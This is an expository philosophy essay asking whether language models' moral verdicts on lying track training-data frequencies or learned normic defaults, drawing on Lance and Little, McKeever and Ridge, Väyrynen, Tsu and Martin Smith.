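# Statistical Regularity and Normic Defaults in the Moral Behavior of Neural Networks

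## Two explanations of why a model calls lying wrong

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Most of these programs' replies to moral questions are unsurprising. If someone asks whether it is wrong to lie to a friend, the reply will nearly always be yes. Such a reply is a moral verdict, which is a statement that an act is wrong, permissible or required, or a choice to act accordingly, such as declining to write a lie.

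There are two explanations of why a model might call lying wrong. The first is frequency tracking. In the writing the model learned from, people who discuss lying to friends mostly condemn it, and the model outputs the most common verdict for such cases. The second is that training gave the model a default that lying is wrong under normal conditions, so a case in which it is not wrong needs an explanation. Philosophers call generalizations of this kind "normic".

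Both explanations fit a model's answers to nearly every question one would think to ask. In *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie*, Tsu (2009) describes a Taiwanese card game called "Bluffing" in which telling lies is part of the play. Tsu holds that a lie in that game is not wrong, and that the fact that it is a lie does not even count against it. A model will probably output "permissible" here too. Frequency tracking can explain this answer because people write a great deal about poker and similar games and hardly anyone condemns the bluffs, so the most common verdict on lies at the card table is that they are fine. A default can also explain it, since a game whose players have all agreed to the deception is not a normal setting for a statement. Both explanations therefore predict "wrong" in the friend's case and "permissible" in the card player's. Adding more familiar cases,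 such as the surprise party or the murderer at the door asking where the victim is, does not help much, because people have often written about them, and what they wrote mostly follows the exceptions that a sensible default would allow anyway.

### How training produces a verdict

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed a stretch of it to a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a confident wrong guess gets a large penalty. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

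Suppose the words "lying to a friend is" occur 100 times in the training text, 90 times before "wrong" and ten times before "fine". If the network gives "wrong" the probability p, its average penalty is −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p). This is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.47 at p = 0.99. The penalty is lowest, at 0.33, when p = 0.9, which is the share of "wrong" in the text. In general, no predictor can beat one whose probabilities equal the true shares, so training pushes a model's outputs toward frequencies.

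These shares depend on context, though. If the preceding words in the network's input mention a card table, the relevant share is the one among lies at card tables, where "wrong" may be rare. A context-conditional frequency is the share of a verdict among training cases that have the same described features as the present case. Any serious version of frequency tracking has to use shares of this kind, and a model that works this way will not condemn every lie in the same words. Almost no passage longer than a few words has occurred before in exactly the same form, so the network cannot look up a share and has to estimate it from similar cases. What the network has learned determines which similarities matter.

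A network could learn a default because the penalty depends only on its output probabilities, not on how it computes them. A network that combined a compact generalization about lying with a stock of facts that suspend it might predict human moral writing very well. It might even do better on rare cases than a network that relied on local tallies, if human writers reason in something like that way themselves. So learning *from* frequencies does not settle whether a model's verdicts track them. Children also learn "lying is wrong" from examples. But the objective does not require a default, since a good enough set of tallies would result in the same low penalty.

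Developers then train the model further, usually starting with written examples of good answers. Next, human raters (or another model) compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the developers adjust the network to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. They commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the original model. In the standard formulation, the optimal probability of each answer is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward score (a measure of how strongly raters prefer it), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If "wrong" led "fine" by 9 to 1 after the first stage, and the preferences favor it by a further factor of 20, the odds become 180 to 1. The old frequencies still affect the output, but it no longer matches the frequencies in any text that people wrote.

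Both explanations predict the rise in confidence from 90 to over 99 percent, so the rise is not evidence of a default. The rated answers are also training data, and the model may be tracking the verdict that raters most often favored in similar cases. Or the ratings may have strengthened a default that was already there.

### Defaults, defeaters and generic sentences

The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the word "normic" in 1959, in an essay on truisms as the grounds for historical explanations. Carl Hempel had proposed that to explain an event is to derive it from a general law. Historians seldom have such laws, but they do have truisms about how people normally behave, and Scriven argued that these can justify an explanation even though they have exceptions. Schurz (2001), in *What is ‘Normal’?*, later gave normic laws the form "if A, then normally B" and found them throughout daily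 life and the sciences of living things, from biology to the humanities. Schurz also tried to repair Hempel's model with normic laws, an attempt that Schumann (2019) criticizes in *Can Normic Laws Save Hempel’s Model of Historical Explanation?*.

A normic default is a generalization of the form "if A, then normally B", where "normally" does not mean "in most cases". That last clause is disputed. Schurz thinks a normic law does imply that most As are Bs, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* lists John McCarthy and Ruth Millikan among those who have challenged the implication. If Schurz were right about morality too, what is normal would usually also be what happens in most cases, and the two explanations of a model's verdict would be harder to tell apart.

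A default adds to "often" a rule about which cases need an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this with the example of pain, following the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. If pain is bad by default, nothing further has to make it bad, but something must explain any case in which it is not. Likewise, if lying is wrong by default, a lie that is not wrong needs an explanation. By contrast, knowing only that nine in ten lies are wrong gives no more reason to ask why the tenth is not wrong than to ask why the other nine are.

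Default reasoning applies such a generalization to a particular case. Someone who knows only that Ann lied to Bo concludes that Ann did wrong, but withdraws the conclusion on learning that the two were playing Bluffing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes the premises in such reasoning as supporting the conclusion only tentatively, and further information can defeat it.

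The fact about the game is a defeater, which is a fact that stops a consideration from counting as it normally does. An enabler is a fact that must be present for a consideration to count as a reason, but is not part of that reason. The encyclopedia's entry on particularism illustrates both with a joke. The fact that a remark is funny is normally a reason to make it. A receptive audience enables that reason, and the reason may be defeated if the remark is also offensive. With lying, one could call the hearer's expectation of the truth an enabler and the rules of the game a defeater, although the same facts can often be classified as either.

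The verdict "lying is wrong" is a generic sentence, a general statement without a quantifier such as "all" or "most". In *Moral Principles as Generics*, Ravi Thakral notes that such sentences can be true despite counterinstances and don't specify how many instances must conform. For example, "ducks lay eggs" is true although only female ducks of breeding age do, while people reject "books are paperbacks" even though most books are. Similarly, "stealing is wrong" doesn't specify how many acts of stealing are wrong.

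A model's statement that "lying is wrong" is very weak evidence of how the model reached it, because the same sentence could report a statistical regularity or express a normic default. Not all generics state what is normal, either. Thakral notes that "typically" fits well into "tigers have stripes" but badly into "mosquitos carry West Nile Virus". He also doubts that a moral generic gives much support to a verdict on any particular act, which is a reason to test a model on individual cases as well as on generics.

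### Two distinctions that look similar

The contrast between frequency and default differs from the contrast between a strict rule and a rule with exceptions, though the two are easily confused. Under a strict rule against lying, every lie is wrong, so one innocent bluff refutes the rule. Writing in the exceptions seldom rescues it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of killing, where the rule needs an exception for self-defense, and that exception needs its own exception for excessive force, with no obvious place to stop. A rule that birds fly has the same problem, since the list of things that can keep a bird from flying is endless.

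Frequency tracking and defaults both allow exceptions. A pattern that holds in 90 percent of cases fails in the other 10 percent, and a default can fail in abnormal cases. So if a model does not call the bluff wrong, we can conclude only that it is not applying a strict rule. Counting the exceptions it allows would not tell us whether it is tracking frequencies or applying a default.

Unlike a tally, a default can become untestable, because "lying is wrong unless something interferes" can shrink to "lying is wrong unless it isn't", which no output could contradict. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey address a parallel problem in scientific laws, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on laws that hold "other things being equal". They argue that anyone who adds this clause to a law promises to explain each counterinstance by an independent factor, for which there is evidence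 besides the counterinstance itself. Critics have shown that this condition is too easy to meet, because nearly every failure has some independent cause, but it is still a useful minimum for research on models. Anyone who credits a model with a default about lying should be able to identify the defeater in each exceptional case, and have grounds besides the model's odd verdict for calling it a defeater.

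The other contrast is between an outweighed reason and a cancelled one. Suppose a lie saves a life. On the usual view, the lie still counts against the act, but saving the life counts for more, so the act is right on balance. In a bluffing game, there was no duty not to lie in the first place. Both acts are permissible, so a yes-or-no question about permissibility cannot distinguish them. A follow-up question about what the liar owes afterwards might, because a person who deceived a friend to protect someone else may owe the friend an explanation, while nobody owes one for a bluff. But stories about justified lies often include an apology, unlike stories about poker, so a model that tracked frequencies could also answer the follow-up correctly.

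Strictly, only the bluff involves a defeater as defined above. The philosophers Mark Lance and Margaret Little, whose account of moral generalizations bears most directly on defaults, instead hold that lying is wrong under privileged conditions, the conditions under which the generalization holds. On their account, both the murderer at the door and the deceptive game fall outside these conditions.

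### Where the two explanations part

The two explanations can give different answers when circumstances change. Suppose card players agree to declare their cards truthfully for one hand so that a child can learn the rules, and one of them lies about a card. The lie superficially resembles thousands of harmless bluffs, so frequency tracking would favor "permissible" unless the training text held enough cases with a similar agreement. A default gives "wrong" because the players' consent to deception made bluffing harmless, and they have withdrawn that consent for this hand.

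Frequencies can also change while the question stays the same. Suppose that developers train their next model on text with a huge number of fragments from games of deception, and that most of the fragments do not mention the game. Someone then asks the model whether Ann was wrong to tell Bo something she knew to be false. This is an unmarked case, because its description does not mention whether conditions are normal. Most training cases with just those features are now innocent, so frequency tracking predicts that the verdict will flip. If the model has a default that survived training, the verdict should stay the same, because nothing in the question indicates a defeater. Thakral makes a similar claim about morality when he holds that stealing would still be wrong if overwhelmingly many actual thefts turned out to be exceptional, and he cites Pekka Väyrynen's view that a principle against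 lying can be true "even if only few lies happened in fact to be wrong". Whether a network's default would survive such training is a separate, empirical question.

Developers face both kinds of change. They test a model mostly on familiar cases, but people then use it in unfamiliar ones, and the mix of training text differs from one model to the next. A good score on the familiar cases therefore doesn't show how the model will judge lying after either change. A default is also not always safer. On a website for deception games, a model that treats every unmarked lie as wrong would flag many players for playing normally, while a model that had learned how rarely lies are called wrong there would not.

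Philosophical argument addresses whether the distinction between the two explanations is sound. Behavioral tests with generic sentences and moral rules show which exceptions models allow and when they withdraw a conclusion. Three other kinds of evidence are closer to the cause of a verdict: training experiments that vary the frequencies in the data, the reasons that models learn and give, and interventions, in which researchers change a network's internal activity to see how its output changes.

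## Lance and Little on moral generalizations that allow exceptions

Mark Lance and Margaret Little developed their account in a series of papers from 2004 to 2008, partly to deal with a difficulty in their own position. Both had defended moral particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on moral principles. Particularists usually argue for this view from holism about reasons, the idea that a feature can count against an act in one situation and be irrelevant in another, or even count in the act's favor. Pain counts against most acts that cause it, but a runner may think that the pain of a race is part of what makes finishing it an achievement.

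### Pain and shoelace color

In a 2000 paper, Little took holism as far as saying that any feature may matter morally in the right story, "from shoelace colour to the day of the week". McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, object that holism alone then gives no sense in which pain is closer to wrongness than shoelace color is, since each can count for an act, against it or neither way. Lance and Little had already observed that under unqualified holism, lying and killing seem no more closely connected with wrongness than truth-telling and healing are, although a morally wise person surely knows that pain and shoelace color are very different.

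Lance and Little hold that pain counts against an act *defeasibly*. Shoelace color can count in various ways in various contexts, but it "has none of them defeasibly". They don't explain this difference by how often each one matters, though pain may nearly always count against an act and shoelace color hardly ever count at all. They think pain would keep its connection with badness even in a world where most pain was unobjectionable.

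Not every particularist thinks the problem needs an answer of this kind. Hicks (2014) reports in *Particularism Doesn't Flatten* that Alan Thomas accepts that the landscape is flat. Hicks instead denies that every feature can matter directly. Suppose someone assaults a stranger, partly because the stranger's neo-Nazi tattoo led the attacker to expect violence. The pain matters directly, but the tattoo matters only through the beliefs and fears it causes. A particularist can hold that shoelace color, like the tattoo, matters only indirectly, if at all, and still deny that there are true moral principles. If Hicks is right, particularists don't need Lance and Little's account to solve this problem. But anyone who thinks that lying is wrong, and that some lies are not, still has to explain what connects lying with wrongness when the connection can fail.

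### Fish eggs, matches and crab-people

Lance and Little call their generalizations defeasible, meaning that they have exceptions and still explain. As Robinson (2008), in *Moral Principles Are Not Moral Laws*, puts their view, "Fs are G" means roughly that in privileged conditions all Fs are G. For lying, this becomes the claim that in privileged conditions the fact that an act is a lie counts against it, even if other considerations outweigh that fact in the end. Väyrynen, in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, gives the formal version:

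P(∀x)(Gx □→ Mx)

The box-arrow between two statements means that if the first were true, the second would be true. The part after P therefore means that, for any act, if it were a lie, its being a lie would count against it. P restricts this to privileged conditions. The formula does not depend on how many actual lies fall inside those conditions.

The standard example is "fish eggs turn into fish". Peter Levine notes in a blog post on the account that very few of them do. Predators and pollution destroy many of them. Lance and Little hold that the sentence is still true because it conveys something about what a fish egg is. A biologist who classified fish eggs by their most common outcome would call them food for other animals, and would then have trouble explaining where fish come from.

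A struck match lights, though not if it is wet. Lance and Little imagine people living in a watery Atlantis, where no match ever lights. When these people move to the Australian outback, they generally succeed in lighting their matches. They can have the concept of a match before they move, even though the privileged conditions for it never occur in Atlantis. Lance and Little write that such a concept marks some conditions as privileged "however frequent or rare they may contingently be".

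For a moral case, McKeever and Ridge adapt an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. They imagine rational creatures with crab-like bodies and shells so tough that they are very hard to hurt from outside. Nearly all the creatures' pain comes from athletic effort, and this pain is assumed to count in favor of the effort. If 95 of every 100 pains are athletic, someone who infers "there is a reason against this" from "this is painful" will be wrong 95 times out of 100, while someone who infers "there is a reason for this" will be right 95 times. On Lance and Little's account, pain in this world still counts defeasibly against acts and does not count defeasibly in their favor. A high success rate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of inference Lance and Little mean.

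The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces particularism back to Aristotle, who wrote that moral generalizations hold only "for the most part". That phrase sounds statistical, and Lance and Little need some other way to limit a generalization, which they found in the philosophy of science. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, Lange (2002) argues that a law has to support reliable inference across the circumstances relevant to a particular science, and need not correspond to a regularity in any straightforward way. One of Lange's examples is the "area law" in biogeography, which relates the number of species on an island to the island's size. Biogeographers want to know how many species Montserrat would have if it were half as large, but they do not have to know how species would be distributed if the Moon had never formed. A failure of the law in the second case would therefore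 not count against it.

Lance and Little similarly use a discipline's aims to determine the possible situations in which its generalizations must hold. According to Robinson, they also identify two distinguishing features of a law. It supports conclusions about an especially broad range of hypothetical cases, and each confirming instance gives some support to every other instance. A frequency can also support predictions, but only about cases drawn from the same mix. The crab-people example shows that such predictions can fail when the mix changes.

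### What makes a condition privileged

Privilege comes in several varieties. In the case of fish eggs, the privileged conditions are those that reveal a thing's nature. This sounds like old-fashioned metaphysics, in which eggs contain a built-in tendency toward becoming fish, but Lance and Little dismiss that picture. On Robinson's reading, they think that people treat an outcome as an expression of a thing's nature because it is useful, for the purposes of some theory, not to ask for an explanation of that outcome. If an egg becomes a fish, an ecologist asks nothing further. If it does not, the ecologist looks for a predator or a pollutant. (An embryologist, working at another level, will want the successful development explained as well.)

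For killing, the privileged conditions are those in which things are morally in order, so killing counts against an act unless something is already morally wrong. Self-defense fits this well, since the exception arises only when someone attacks. Again, how often the exception occurs does not matter. In a country under invasion, most killings in a given month might be justified acts of defense, but killing would still count against an act whenever nobody was doing anything wrong.

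One might object that "morally in order" is itself a moral description, so people must know the answer before they can apply the rule. The philosopher Alan Goldman argues that principles cannot settle disagreements unless people can state their conditions in non-moral terms. Väyrynen replies that ordinary moral and legal reasoning uses evaluative terms all the time, and that non-moral wording does not guarantee agreement, since lawyers dispute what counts as a vehicle under a ban on vehicles in a park. Väyrynen seems right about human reasoning, but a researcher who wants to test someone's grasp of a default still needs some independent grounds for calling a situation out of order.

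Lying in the board game Diplomacy needs a different treatment. Players negotiate alliances and then break them, and the game is no fun without a lot of lying. Nothing is morally amiss among friends around the board, yet Lance and Little hold that a lie told as part of the game does not count against the move at all. The case is exceptional because of an explanatory asymmetry, in that it can be understood only through the normal case, and not the reverse. One can understand why lying to a colleague is wrong without having heard of any game, but to understand why lying in Diplomacy is harmless, one has to see the players as having agreed to the game in a setting where lying had its usual import. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Challenging Moral Particularism*, a review of a 2008 collection that includes one of their papers, summarizes the reason, which is that consent to such a game would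 be hard to understand if lying were not normally wrong.

The same idea explains why pain can count in favor of an athletic challenge or a justified punishment, as Lance and Little allow. Enduring pain is impressive only because pain is something to avoid, and pain can serve as a punishment for the same reason. Little describes such deviant cases as intelligible only "by reference to a paradigm that carries the privileged valence", where "valence" means whether a feature counts for or against an act.

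McKeever and Ridge doubt that these varieties belong to a single kind, and killing and Diplomacy do look different. With killing, the departure from normal is a wrong that somebody has done, while in Diplomacy it is an agreement that nobody objects to. A person could reliably recognize one sort of departure and be bad at recognizing the other.

### Skill with exceptions

No one can list everything that might keep a match from lighting or a bird from flying. The exceptions to moral generalizations may be just as hard to list. Hicks formulates particularism as the view that any purely descriptive condition that guaranteed a feature's moral import would have to mention infinitely many facts. No one could understand "lying is wrong" if doing so required knowing the list of exceptions.

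Lance and Little therefore treat this understanding as a practical skill. People who grasp the concept of a match know roughly when striking one will work, and don't waste matches when it has no chance. Little extends this to ethics, writing that "mastery of moral concepts is mastery of defeasible generalizations". Someone who could apply the word "lie" correctly, but had no idea that lies normally count against an act, would not fully understand lying as a moral concept. By contrast, someone can be fully competent in ethics without ever having considered how shoelace color might matter.

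The skill includes both noticing a departure and working out what follows from it. Suppose that halfway through a game of Diplomacy, a player falsely shouts that the kitchen is on fire so they can look at another player's notes. Someone who had only memorized "lies in Diplomacy are fine" would let this pass, but someone who understands why those lies are fine can see that the players agreed to be misled about alliances and troop movements, not about fires. Väyrynen, who disagrees with Lance and Little on other points, agrees that a person can make such judgments reliably without first learning any particular list of exceptions.

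Lance and Little also give generalizations a role in single judgments. Jonathan Dancy holds that whether something is a reason can depend on how the considerations in the case at hand combine. Lance and Little reply that a reason is something one can reason *from*, and that accepting an inference in one case means accepting it in some other contexts too. Robinson grants that if one fact explains another, similar facts will explain similar ones in relevantly similar situations, but denies that this implies the generalization does any of the explaining.

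### Whether lying has a nature

Tsu rejects Lance and Little's comparison between lies and fish eggs. Fish eggs have a genetic make-up that enables them to become fish, and biologists can watch them develop in a laboratory, away from predators and pollutants. Tsu argues that we can't isolate lies in this way, because a lie always involves a liar, a motive, a person who hears it, and consequences, each of which can affect its moral status. If we take these away, it is unclear that any lie remains. Tsu concludes that there is no "moral laboratory" for studying lying by itself, so we have no grounds for thinking that lying has a nature that makes it count against an act.

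The comparison is better than Tsu allows, because a laboratory tank is also a context, with the water, oxygen and suitable temperature that an egg needs to survive. The biologist keeps the circumstances in which eggs develop, and Lance and Little do much the same with lying. They could also agree that lying has no context-free nature, since the "natures" in their account depend on what it is useful to treat as needing no explanation. Tsu takes them to hold that lying is *always* wrong-making, which is hard to reconcile with what they write about Diplomacy.

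In a second argument, Tsu asks what would prevent us from choosing other privileged conditions if our purposes determine which ones count. If "privileged conditions" just means the conditions in which lying is wrong, then "in privileged conditions, lying is wrong" is trivially true. Lance and Little therefore need an independent way to identify the conditions, and they appeal to practical understanding, as with the people who do not waste their matches. Tsu replies that successful practice does not reveal which conditions someone treats as privileged. The Atlanteans who light matches in the outback may regard lighting as what matches normally do, and the sea as a place that interferes. Or they may regard *not* lighting as normal, and the outback as an odd place where matches burst into flame. Either way, they strike matches in the outback and leave them alone at home. This is an instance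 of a general thesis associated with the philosopher W.V. Quine, that incompatible hypotheses can fit the same data.

This argument is correct about when people strike matches, and it also applies to a language model's moral verdicts. The best reply is to look at what people investigate as well as when they strike. Lance and Little's privilege concerns which cases need an explanation, so it should affect what people ask about. If a match fails in dry weather, someone who thinks matches normally light will look for a cause, such as damp in the box. Someone who thinks matches normally fail has no reason to look, and should instead be puzzled when one lights. The two hypotheses about the Atlanteans therefore predict different questions and different repairs. Tsu could answer that a defender of the reversed hypothesis can adjust it again, by supposing that the Atlanteans have learned how matches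 behave in the outback and investigate whatever is unusual there. But each adjustment makes the reversed hypothesis more complicated, which is a legitimate reason to prefer its rival.

### Whether "on by default" means anything

Dancy says that some reasons "arrive switched on", although circumstances may switch them off, while others need an enabler to switch them on. We could therefore define a default reason as one that needs no enabler, but McKeever and Ridge first point out that every reason needs at least one. Nobody has a reason to do what they cannot do, so my promise to meet a friend for lunch gives me a reason to go only if I am able to. We can easily repair the definition by ignoring the enablers that all reasons share and calling a reason "default" if it needs no others.

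Their main argument is that the repaired version fails too, because "needs an enabler" and "can be defeated" come to the same thing. They ask us to suppose that exactly two facts can defeat pain as a reason against an act. One is that the pain is part of achieving some excellence, and the other is that it is part of a deserved punishment. Then there is also an enabler, namely the fact that the pain is *neither* part of an excellence *nor* deserved. The four possible cases look like this:

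| Part of an excellence? | Deserved? | Is a defeater present? | Is the "neither" enabler present? | Does the pain count against the act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

One can describe the last column by saying that pain is on by default and either defeater turns it off, or that pain is off by default and the "neither" fact turns it on. The two descriptions agree in every case. McKeever and Ridge add that the "neither" fact can explain, as a real enabler should. Someone who assumed that the pain was a deserved punishment, and wondered why anyone objected to it, would learn something on hearing that it was not. Adding more defeaters would only make the enabler longer. So the only reasons that need no enabler are those that nothing can defeat, and "default" just means "invariable".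 The word therefore cannot separate pain from shoelace color *among* the reasons that vary with context, as particularists wanted it to.

I think this succeeds against any attempt to find the default in the finished pattern of verdicts. But the table has no row for a case in which nobody knows whether the pain is deserved. If all I know is that an act will hurt someone, and pain is on by default, I may conclude that there is a reason against it. If pain is off until something turns it on, I should wait until I have learned that the "neither" fact holds. The two descriptions agree once all the facts are in and recommend different conclusions before that. This suits Lance and Little better than it suits Dancy, who takes the distinction to concern pain itself, because their account is about which inferences are proper. (Whether a network could have something that is physically on by default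 is another matter, and depends on its internals.)

McKeever and Ridge also offer an explanation of the missing row, which matters here because it makes frequency relevant again. They think "default" is a sensible notion if we read it pragmatically, as what goes without saying in a conversation. Suppose Sally explains why Harry is upset by saying that he ran into Helen. Her friends need no further explanation, because they all know about the bitter divorce. Similarly, we can explain why an act is objectionable by saying that it would hurt someone, because pain almost always counts against an act, everyone knows this, and everyone knows that everyone knows it. The crab-people would have other expectations, and McKeever and Ridge think they very likely would not find it plausible that pain is a default reason against an act. Our own intuitions about defaults would then reflect how common the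 exceptions are where we live.

If that is all a default amounts to, then treating an unmarked lie as wrong by default differs little from knowing that most lies are wrong. Lance and Little's best reply is that there is an explanatory asymmetry. Even among the crab-people, where pain usually comes from effort, one cannot see why enduring pain is admirable without seeing pain as something to avoid. In that world, the question of what goes without saying has a different answer from the question of what explains what. McKeever and Ridge concede that the asymmetry is real. Many people who reject retributive punishment understand why pain counts against an act, but nobody could understand pain as a fitting punishment without knowing why people avoid it.

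They do not think the asymmetry helps with Diplomacy. In the game, lying stops counting against an act but does not count in its favor, and they argue that this weaker kind of asymmetry is trivial. Understanding why something is *not* a reason in one case always requires some idea of how it could be a reason in another, so every reason that can be defeated would qualify. They would limit the asymmetry to features that can count both for and against an act. They think deception never counts in an act's favor, since the reason to bluff in poker is to win money. Deception would therefore not qualify, although it is as central to morality as pain.

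I am not convinced that the Diplomacy case is trivial. Water stops a match from lighting, and one can say what water is without mentioning matches. The players' agreement is different because they agree to suspend an objection they would otherwise have, so the defeater's content includes the normal case. This reply works less well for another of Lance and Little's examples, a lie to a government death squad agent who is hunting for the speaker's activist daughter. If there is no reason at all against that lie, as some people think, then the agent's purpose removes the reason, and one can describe a plan to murder someone without mentioning lies.

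McKeever and Ridge also argue that the asymmetry does not match the difference between central and peripheral reasons. If sadism makes pleasure count against an act, a strict puritan could understand why while denying that pleasure ever counts in an act's favor. So pleasure is a central reason that can count for or against an act, yet it shows no asymmetry. This damages Lance and Little's answer to the flattening problem, which needed the asymmetry to separate all the central reasons from all the peripheral ones, but it does much less damage to a claim about lying alone.

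### Whether the generalizations explain anything

Robinson objects that Lance and Little's generalizations are the wrong kind of thing to be moral principles. A principle such as "promises ought to be kept" does three things. It explains why Robinson ought to keep a particular promise. It makes certain hypothetical claims true, such as that a promise to feed the neighbors' cats would have obligated Robinson to feed them. And it grounds a necessary connection between promising and being obligated, barring unusual circumstances such as coercion.

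A mere regularity does not explain its instances or support counterfactuals. Suppose that all the coins in Robinson's pocket are pennies. This does not explain why any one of them is a penny, and it does not mean that the quarter on the desk would have been a penny if it had been in the pocket. So a regularity can hold in every case and still explain nothing, and a high frequency is not enough to make it a principle.

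Lance and Little agree that laws are more than mere regularities, and say that the difference lies in the inferences laws support. Robinson objects that this describes what laws can do without explaining what enables them to do it. If some further feature of the world enables them to support these inferences, Robinson argues, that feature should be called the principle. He draws a comparison with the baseball rule that three strikes put a batter out. The rule explains why the batter is out, and it also makes it true that a player now on first base would have been out after a third strike. Robinson thinks that moral principles are probably dispositions, such as people's power to bind themselves by promising.

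Lance and Little can accept most of this. They set out to describe what a law contributes to knowledge, and leave open whether anything informative can be said about which aspects of reality it captures. Robinson acknowledges that they do not claim to answer the question about grounds, and accepts that some moral generalizations hold other things being equal. So the disagreement is largely about what should be called a "principle", and has little bearing on whether a person or a model reasons with a default. An umpire can apply the three-strikes rule without a view about what makes it binding. The objection does, however, limit what Lance and Little may mean by calling their generalizations "genuinely explanatory". They can mean that the generalizations help people understand moral facts and infer new ones, but not that they make the moral facts what they are.

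### Hedged principles as a rival

Väyrynen's account, the main rival to Lance and Little's, starts from a question they leave unanswered: if an act's being a lie is a reason not to do it, why is it a reason? Väyrynen calls the answer the normative basis of the reason. A hedged principle about lying then has this form: an act's being a lie is always a reason not to do it, provided that the act has the property that is the normative basis of that reason. A permissible exception is a lie that lacks this property.

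Two simplified theories illustrate this. On the first, lies are objectionable when and because they help undermine useful practices such as trusting other people's word. On the second, they are objectionable when and because the hearer has a right to the truth. Diplomacy can be an exception on both theories. Lies in the game are harmless on the first theory as long as they do not make the players distrust each other afterward, and harmless on the second because the players knew what they were consenting to. If the game damages the players' friendships, there is a reason against the lies on the first theory but still none on the second. On the second theory, the death squad agent also has no right to the truth, given what the agent would do with it.

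Väyrynen argues that this improves on several other ways to allow for exceptions, such as adding the empty clause "unless something interferes" or listing the exceptions. Even a list short enough to learn would not explain why those cases are exceptions. The normative basis explains both why an ordinary lie is wrong and why an exceptional one is not. It also accounts for exceptions to exceptions. A promise made under threat usually does not bind, but it may bind if the threat was the only way to make a would-be killer promise not to kill, because the promise's normative basis can still be present.

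Väyrynen objects that Lance and Little explain exceptions as departures from privileged conditions but do not explain why those conditions are privileged. They treat that as a basic fact about lying or pain. Väyrynen suspects that a person can fully understand what pain is without knowing in which conditions it is bad. Normative bases make it unnecessary to treat privilege as basic, because the privileged conditions for lying are those in which a lie has the property that makes it objectionable.

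This is an advantage when the basis is known. Someone who knows that lies are wrong because of the hearer's right to the truth can judge the false fire alarm during a Diplomacy game more easily than someone who knows only that games are not normal conditions. But the hedged principle does not identify the basis. Väyrynen leaves that to substantive moral theory, and philosophers have long disagreed about it. Robinson adds that a hedged principle, like Lance and Little's generalizations, gets its explanatory power from something else, in this case the normative basis.

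Väyrynen also concedes that the basis may have exceptions of its own, which helps Lance and Little. Perhaps lying is objectionable because it undermines the hearer's autonomy, but some hearers may deserve to have their autonomy undermined. One can then look for a deeper basis that explains this exception too. If the search ends in a property that always counts the same way, the theory does not need privileged conditions at the most basic level, though a thoroughgoing particularist will doubt that such a property exists. If it ends in a property that only normally counts that way, the theory again needs an account of "normally", which Schurz and Martin Smith try to give.

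## How being normal differs from being frequent

Martin Smith, in *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010), developed an account of "normally" to explain when evidence justifies a belief. A common view is that the evidence must make the belief probable enough. Smith calls this the risk minimization conception, because it treats justification as keeping the chance of error low. Smith thinks that justified belief also requires a different relation between evidence and belief, called normic support, and may require nothing else.

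### The blue screen and the late commuter

Suppose that whenever a computer starts, it picks one of a million equally likely numbers, and that one of them produces a red background while the rest produce a blue one. Smith turns the computer on and leaves the room without looking at the screen. Then Bruce, who knows nothing about the random numbers, walks in and sees a blue screen. On Smith's evidence, the probability that the screen is blue is 99.9999 percent. On Bruce's evidence it is presumably lower, since people do occasionally hallucinate or see a screen in strange lighting. Yet Bruce can say that the screen is blue, while Smith should say only that it is almost certainly blue, and should go and look.

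If Bruce is wrong, something has interfered with his eyesight or with the light, whereas Smith could be wrong without any interference, because the red number needs no more explanation than any of the blue ones. A computer's random numbers usually come from an algorithm, which does explain why the red number came up, but it explains the blue numbers in exactly the same way. The two cases differ in whether the exception needs a kind of explanation that the ordinary case does not.

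Smith turns this into a definition by ranking possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, from more to less normal. Evidence E normically supports a claim P when, among the worlds where E holds, the most normal ones where P is true are more normal than the most normal ones where P is false. For Bruce, E is the fact that the screen looks blue. Worlds in which it looks blue but isn't contain a hallucination or a strange light, so they are less normal than worlds in which it is blue. For Smith, E is the fact about the odds. A world in which the red number comes up is just as normal as one in which a blue number does, so E does not normically support the claim that the screen is blue, even if the odds are a billion to one.

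The definition also applies to lies. Let E be the fact that Ann lied to Bo, and P the claim that she did wrong. If lying is wrong by default, E gives P normic support, because the most normal worlds in which Ann lied and did nothing wrong contain something extra, such as a game of Bluffing, that makes them less normal than worlds in which she lied and did wrong. Knowing only that 95 percent of lies are wrong would not give P normic support, just as knowing the odds does not give normic support to the claim about the screen.

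Evidence E can normically support a claim P even if P doesn't explain E. In *Justification, Normalcy and Evidential Probability*, Smith gives the example of a golfer who watches a well-struck putt roll toward the hole. The golfer's evidence normically supports the claim that the ball will go in, since only a gust of wind or some other interference would stop it. But the ball's going in later doesn't explain what the golfer sees now. This helps with moral claims, because the wrongness of Ann's lie presumably doesn't explain why she told it.

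In *Between Probability and Certainty*, Smith finds some support for the account in legal practice. Suppose that 100 people attended a concert for which the organizers sold only one ticket. Joe was there, so the probability that he is a gatecrasher is 99 percent. Courts in many jurisdictions would not find against Joe on this evidence. They could do so on the word of an eyewitness who says he climbed the fence, although testimony probably makes his guilt less than 99 percent likely. If the witness is wrong, the witness lied or made a mistake, whereas nothing abnormal need have happened for Joe to be the one person with a ticket. The support is modest, since Smith concedes that the practice might reflect an unreasonable bias against statistics. Courts also have other reasons to be reluctant, such as that buying a ticket would protect nobody if attendance were enough for a conviction.

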